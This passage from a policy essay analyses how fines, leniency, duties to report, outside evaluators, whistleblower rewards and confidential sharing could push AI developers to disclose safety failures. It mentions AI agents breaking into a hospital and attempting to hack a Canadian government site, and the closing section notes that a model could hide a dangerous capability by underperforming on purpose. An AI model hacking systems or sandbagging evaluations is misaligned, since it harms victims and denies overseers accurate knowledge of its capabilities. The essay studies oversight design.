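With a €600 million fine, the EU maximum of 3 percent of turnover, reporting is cheaper than silence if the chance of detection is above 25 percent. Reporting is therefore cheaper at 30 and 60 percent, but not at 10 percent. With a $1 million state fine, silence is cheaper at all three. Even with a 60 percent chance of detection, reporting would save money only if it delayed the model by less than about five hours.

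The EU column probably overstates what leniency could achieve. If the developer expected a fine of €60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the threshold would be 77 percent. If the authorities would find out only after the next model's release, staying silent would avoid the delay, and the threshold would be 33 percent even with the maximum fine. But withdrawing a released model could cost more than delaying it.

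### When there is nothing to forgive

A waiver has no value for the weapon finding, so the developer is better off staying silent if there is any chance that nobody will find out. A duty to report, a reward or use protection could change that.

A duty to report works by penalizing silence. To outweigh the delay, the penalty would have to be at least $133 million at a detection probability of 0.6, $467 million at 0.3 and $1.8 billion at 0.1. Representative Moran's federal bill would require the developer to report this finding, with a maximum penalty of $2 million a day. At a detection probability of 0.3, the developer would have to expect about eight months of penalties at that rate, if caught, for reporting to be cheaper than silence.

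Use protection, which limits how officials can use what a developer reports, can't easily prevent a delayed release, because a government that learns of a weapon capability may want that delay. The report would be nearly useless if officials couldn't act on it.

A lower reporting threshold might help more. For a hypothetical government-led AI project, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues for setting the threshold for reporting a capability below the point where its risks become unacceptable. The same idea could apply to private companies. A developer might have to report when its model can reliably explain a few difficult steps in making a pathogen, well before it can guide a novice through all of them. Such a report wouldn't by itself be a reason to stop the release, so the developer would spend some staff time on it instead of losing four weeks' profit.

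Some companies have already promised to share this kind of information. In 2023 they made commitments to the White House, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), to work toward telling governments and one another about "dangerous or emergent capabilities". There was no penalty for breaking them. President Biden issued an executive order on AI later that year, since rescinded, but it didn't require companies to run specific tests or report particular capabilities either.

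### Who else might find out

The two discoveries differ in how easily outsiders could learn of them. A hospital may have security staff who notice a break-in, as Hugging Face did, so 0.6 could be a reasonable estimate of the probability that outsiders find out. An internal test has no victim and leaves no trace on anyone else's computers, so 0.1 may be a better estimate if only a small team knows the result.

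Outside researchers can sometimes spot an AI agent's activity without being able to prove whose agent it was. In October 2026 the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that Transluce found the tactics consistent with activity it had previously attributed to OpenAI, but did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. Canada saw no sign that the agents had got in. A developer in that position can't be sure that staying silent will protect it, but it has less to fear than one whose server name appears in the victim's logs.

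Researchers who test models also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because many developers' terms of service forbid safety research, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbor" to protect this work. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes similar protections for people who responsibly report flaws in computer security.

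The term "safe harbor" can be confusing because people use it for both protecting researchers and leniency towards developers. Protecting researchers raises the chance that someone other than the developer will find a problem, which could make the developer more willing to report it, but it doesn't reduce the developer's fine.

Auditors would be more likely than outsiders to learn of the weapon finding, but only if they could see the company's internal results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Even with better access, an auditor has trouble confirming that a company hasn't left out anything important. Methods that could rule out serious deception by the company don't yet exist.

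### Other enforcers and injured people

So far the example assumes that one authority can settle the whole matter, but a waiver from the European Commission wouldn't stop a US state or the Federal Trade Commission from bringing its own case, and a waiver from California would leave the EU fine in place.

Suppose that once the break-in is known, other authorities have a 20 percent chance of imposing penalties totaling $500 million. That adds $100 million to the average cost of reporting and raises the threshold from 25 to 33 percent. If the hospital, its patients and other customers would also win $300 million in lawsuits, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A developer with a 30 percent chance of detection would then stay silent, despite an offer to waive a €600 million fine.

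In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest laws that would protect developers from liability arising from the reports they make, citing environmental and financial regulation as models. The objection is that an injured patient would bear the loss. Protecting only the report would be fairer than shielding the developer from the whole claim, since the patient could still sue using the hospital's records or the developer's server logs.

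Even that could leave the patient worse off if nobody else knows that an AI agent caused the failure. The agency receiving the report should therefore have to tell the people affected, although this would make lawsuits more likely and developers less willing to report.

Brundage and colleagues are wary of broader protection for developers and warn that offering it in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that the best available precautions couldn't plausibly have prevented. By that standard, a developer that had switched off its own safeguard would have a weak claim to protection.

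### The temptation not to test

A developer can also avoid having to report a dangerous capability by not testing for it. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

Suppose the developer sees a one-in-five chance that a $2 million test will reveal a capability it would have to report. Testing and reporting any such finding would cost it $42 million on average, including the expected cost of the four-week delay, while skipping the test would cost nothing if the law punishes only unreported findings.

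A duty to test would be easier to enforce than a duty to report the results. A regulator can see that a required test report is missing, but it may never learn of a result that the developer has hidden. If the regulator had a 90 percent chance of noticing a missing test, a penalty of about $47 million would be enough to induce the developer to test. If it had a 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden finding, inducing the developer to report that finding would take a penalty of $467 million.

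The developer might still run a weak test and honestly report that it found nothing. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the test methods and check that they draw out what the model can really do.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if they did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This would give developers more reason to test, but regulators would lose reports of problems that the tests missed. Reducing paperwork for minor incidents would be a safer reward than exempting developers from reporting serious ones.

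### A race without accomplices

Unlike the members of a cartel, AI developers that act alone have no partners who might confess first. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so two developers may have models with the same weakness. But sharing a weakness doesn't make them partners in a violation, and neither usually holds evidence of the other's internal failures.

Employees and evaluators could put pressure on an AI developer to report first, as cartel members do to each other. A law could offer a reduced fine only to a developer that reports before they do. Unlike cartel members, they could report without having done anything wrong or wanting leniency for themselves.

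A draft federal bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress contains part of such an arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

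Raising the evaluators' chance of finding and reporting the weapon capability from 10 to 90 percent would cut the penalty needed to make the developer report it from $1.8 billion to about $22 million. The developer's credit would have to expire before the evaluators finished. Otherwise the developer could wait for their conclusions and confess during the 72 hours only if they had found something.

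However, the draft's wording might exclude the weapon finding, because a developer could argue that a risk from a model it doesn't plan to release for months isn't imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, also argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The government could block a release only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a limited set of causes. This might make the developer readier to report by reducing the delay it expects, but it could also leave officials less able to respond.

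The evaluators also have to be willing to report their client. Under the draft, developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator hoping for another contract might still go easy on the developer. Brundage and colleagues recall that Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for the energy company Enron as from auditing it.

People inside a company can come under pressure as well. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, some of Boeing's own employees certified its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39 percent of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. An evaluator working inside an AI company would need to be employed and paid by an outside organization. US regulators already embed inspectors at large financial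 institutions and nuclear plants.

### Paying employees to report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty. It uses the SEC's 10 to 30 percent as a guide and suggests a higher share for AI unless the penalties are large enough to compensate.

For the hospital break-in, 10 to 30 percent of a $1 million state fine is $100,000 to $300,000, while the same share of a €600 million fine is €60 million to €180 million. The smaller sum would be little compensation for losing a career at a leading developer. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

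Rewards paid as a share of penalties have the same gap as leniency, because the weapon finding leads to no fine. A public fund could instead pay a fixed award for revealing a serious danger. Legal protection would also need to cover employees who report a danger in good faith even when the company has broken only its own policy, a change Bommasani and colleagues suggest policymakers consider.

Protection from retaliation may matter more to whistleblowers than money. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, at least 87 percent of whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, while 27 percent had a financial one. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of them, and 43 to 57 percent suffered career harm. Only four reported through a formal channel that could have paid them, so the low figure for financial motives doesn't show that rewards are ineffective.

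The cases are also a small sample of well-known whistleblowers, all of whom got information out. The sample leaves out people who said nothing, the ones a new programme would need to persuade.

Suppose 30 employees know about the break-in and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If the authorities have no other way to find out, the detection probability is 26 percent, just above the original threshold for the maximum EU fine. If a reward raises each person's chance to 2 percent, the detection probability is 45 percent. But the developer could respond by telling only ten employees, which would lower the probability to 18 percent. Fewer people would then know enough to fix the problem or learn from it.

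The race to report might also be too slow for AI. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That may be quick enough for a fraud that lasts several years, but a developer could release several models in that time. Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside the organization, which would give a developer warning and a chance to report first. A short deadline running from the internal complaint, as in the Justice Department's 120-day rule, would prompt the developer to report soon after that warning.

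Rewards could also attract false or useless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance if the office rarely acts on them, but the office needs enough staff to check the tips it receives. Payment might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker say the experimental evidence on this is mixed, and they conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the costs.

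### Conditional leniency for violations found by audit

Brundage and colleagues define a kind of safe harbor that would suit the broken safeguard better than the weapon finding. An organization that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, although serious or bad-faith cases could be excluded. This closely resembles the EPA's Audit Policy. However, the definition appears in their glossary, and their recommendation is to protect people who audit and test AI systems.

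Its main attraction is that it rewards the developer for looking for problems. A company that found the missing safeguard by chance, or heard about it from the hospital, would get a smaller reward or none. Its weakness is that the reward is small: with a maximum fine of $1 million, leniency alone would never cover an audit costing several million dollars.

Leniency could also supplement a reporting duty that companies often ignore. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting systems may work better when companies and regulators share an interest in solving a problem, or when the law adds safe harbors or other incentives. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) similarly proposes combining mandatory reports of high-risk AI incidents in Indian telecoms with liability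 protection for good-faith reports.

The shared-interest condition helps explain which AI reports would be easiest to get. If a new trick defeats the safeguards on several companies' models, each company wants the others to fix the weakness before it causes a public scandal. A company doesn't have the same interest in admitting that it switched off a safeguard to save money.

### Sharing close calls in confidence

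Confidential sharing is better suited to such common problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a separate voluntary database for anonymous reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, would run the database, which would be modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system.

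Kolt and colleagues propose that developers see each other's reports about risks and safeguards only if they contribute their own. Commercially sensitive details about how a company built its model would go only to the government. Access to other developers' reports would give companies a reason to report even when there is no fine to waive. That access would be most valuable to a small developer with few safety staff, and least valuable to a leading developer that thought it already knew more than its rivals.

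Anonymity would be hard to achieve. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a description of an unusual failure might identify the developer. By contrast, a pilot who files a report in aviation is one of many thousands. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think anonymity suits reports shared among developers better than reports sent to the government.

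Employees could stay anonymous more easily than their employers. An agency with no power to punish could accept their reports without the employer having to join the scheme, and could warn other developers about the hazard without naming the company. But a leaked report about a weapon capability could help somebody build a weapon, so the agency would need strong security and would have to withhold some details even from other developers.

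Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. This could penalize silence before any law did. But the developer would have to stand to lose $467 million to outweigh a $200 million delay at a detection probability of 0.3. A smaller deposit might still be enough for close calls that wouldn't delay a release.

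The table compares the options using the two discoveries.

| Option | Hospital break-in and missing safeguard | Weapon finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waived fine | Could help if the fine is large and discovery is likely | No effect | State fines are too small |
| Duty to report, with a large penalty | Could help | Could help | The penalty must be very large if discovery is unlikely |
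| Evaluators with a duty to report | Could help | Could help if they see internal tests | They may depend on the developer |
| Whistleblower's share of the fine | Could help if the fine is large | No effect | Developers may tell fewer staff |
| Fixed whistleblower award | Could help | Could help | An agency must judge how serious the danger is |
| Confidential close-call scheme | Wrong channel, because somebody was hurt | Could help with early signs | Too few developers for anonymity |

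### Would leniency excuse dangerous conduct?

The case against leniency is that a company shouldn't be able to endanger the public and then avoid punishment by reporting itself. This is especially worrying with AI, because an accident could do far more damage than any company could pay for. Some developers might take more risks if they expected leniency for reporting what went wrong.

Supporters can reply that the offer could exclude serious or bad-faith cases, such as those in which a developer's leaders knew that a safeguard was off, hid earlier incidents or lied to an evaluator. Regulators could also keep the power to order a model's withdrawal. A developer might avoid a fine for a missing safeguard but still have to keep its agent offline until it had fixed the problem.

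The exclusion does make reporting less attractive. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the Commission will call its case serious and charge the full €600 million, reporting costs another €150 million on average. That raises the original threshold from 25 to 44 percent. The exclusion would work better if it were based on what managers knew and did, because the company can usually establish that before it reports, whereas the full harm from an incident may take months to emerge.

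The developer should also have to give up whatever it gained by skipping the safeguard, and pay a modest fine. Otherwise, as in the bribery example, breaking the rule and then confessing could cost it nothing or even earn it money.

### The design with the best chance

The most promising design would combine a duty to report dangers with leniency for the violations that those reports reveal:

- **Early reports of capabilities.** Developers would have to run specified tests and report worrying results well before a model became too dangerous to release. Outside evaluators would choose the test methods.
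- **A separate route to the government.** Evaluators would have to report serious findings themselves, and a public body or an industry-wide levy would pay them. Employees could report dangers in confidence, with legal protection and the chance of a fixed award.
- **A large gap between admitting and hiding.** The penalty for concealment would rise with the company's revenue. A developer that reported first and corrected a violation would pay a published, much smaller fine and give up its gain.
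- **Clear exclusions.** Deliberate violations by senior managers, and attempts to conceal them, would get no leniency.
- **One settlement.** A single federal agency would receive the reports, and Congress would stop other US authorities from penalizing the developer again for the same violation. The agency would try to reach a similar agreement with the European Commission.
- **Limited use protection.** Nobody could use the report itself as evidence in a fine or lawsuit, except over a failure to report or a false report. Injured people could still sue, and officials could still act on the danger.
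- **A place for close calls.** A separate agency with no enforcement powers would collect reports of events that harmed nobody and share the lessons.

For the hospital break-in, this design would make reporting harm the developer less and silence harm it more. For the weapon finding, nearly all the pressure to report would come from the duty and the evaluators. No single authority can implement the whole design. California, for example, could publish a leniency policy, but it couldn't bind the Commission, and its $1 million maximum penalty would leave it little leniency to offer.

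The design would still miss a capability that nobody thought to test for, or one that a model concealed by performing badly on purpose. It would also produce no report when staff saw a warning but didn't understand it, as seems to have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Developers the law doesn't cover would have no duty to take part. Even a full waiver would give a few senior people little reason to come forward if they had kept a result to themselves, expected to gain a great deal from releasing the model, and thought the evaluators would never see the test.
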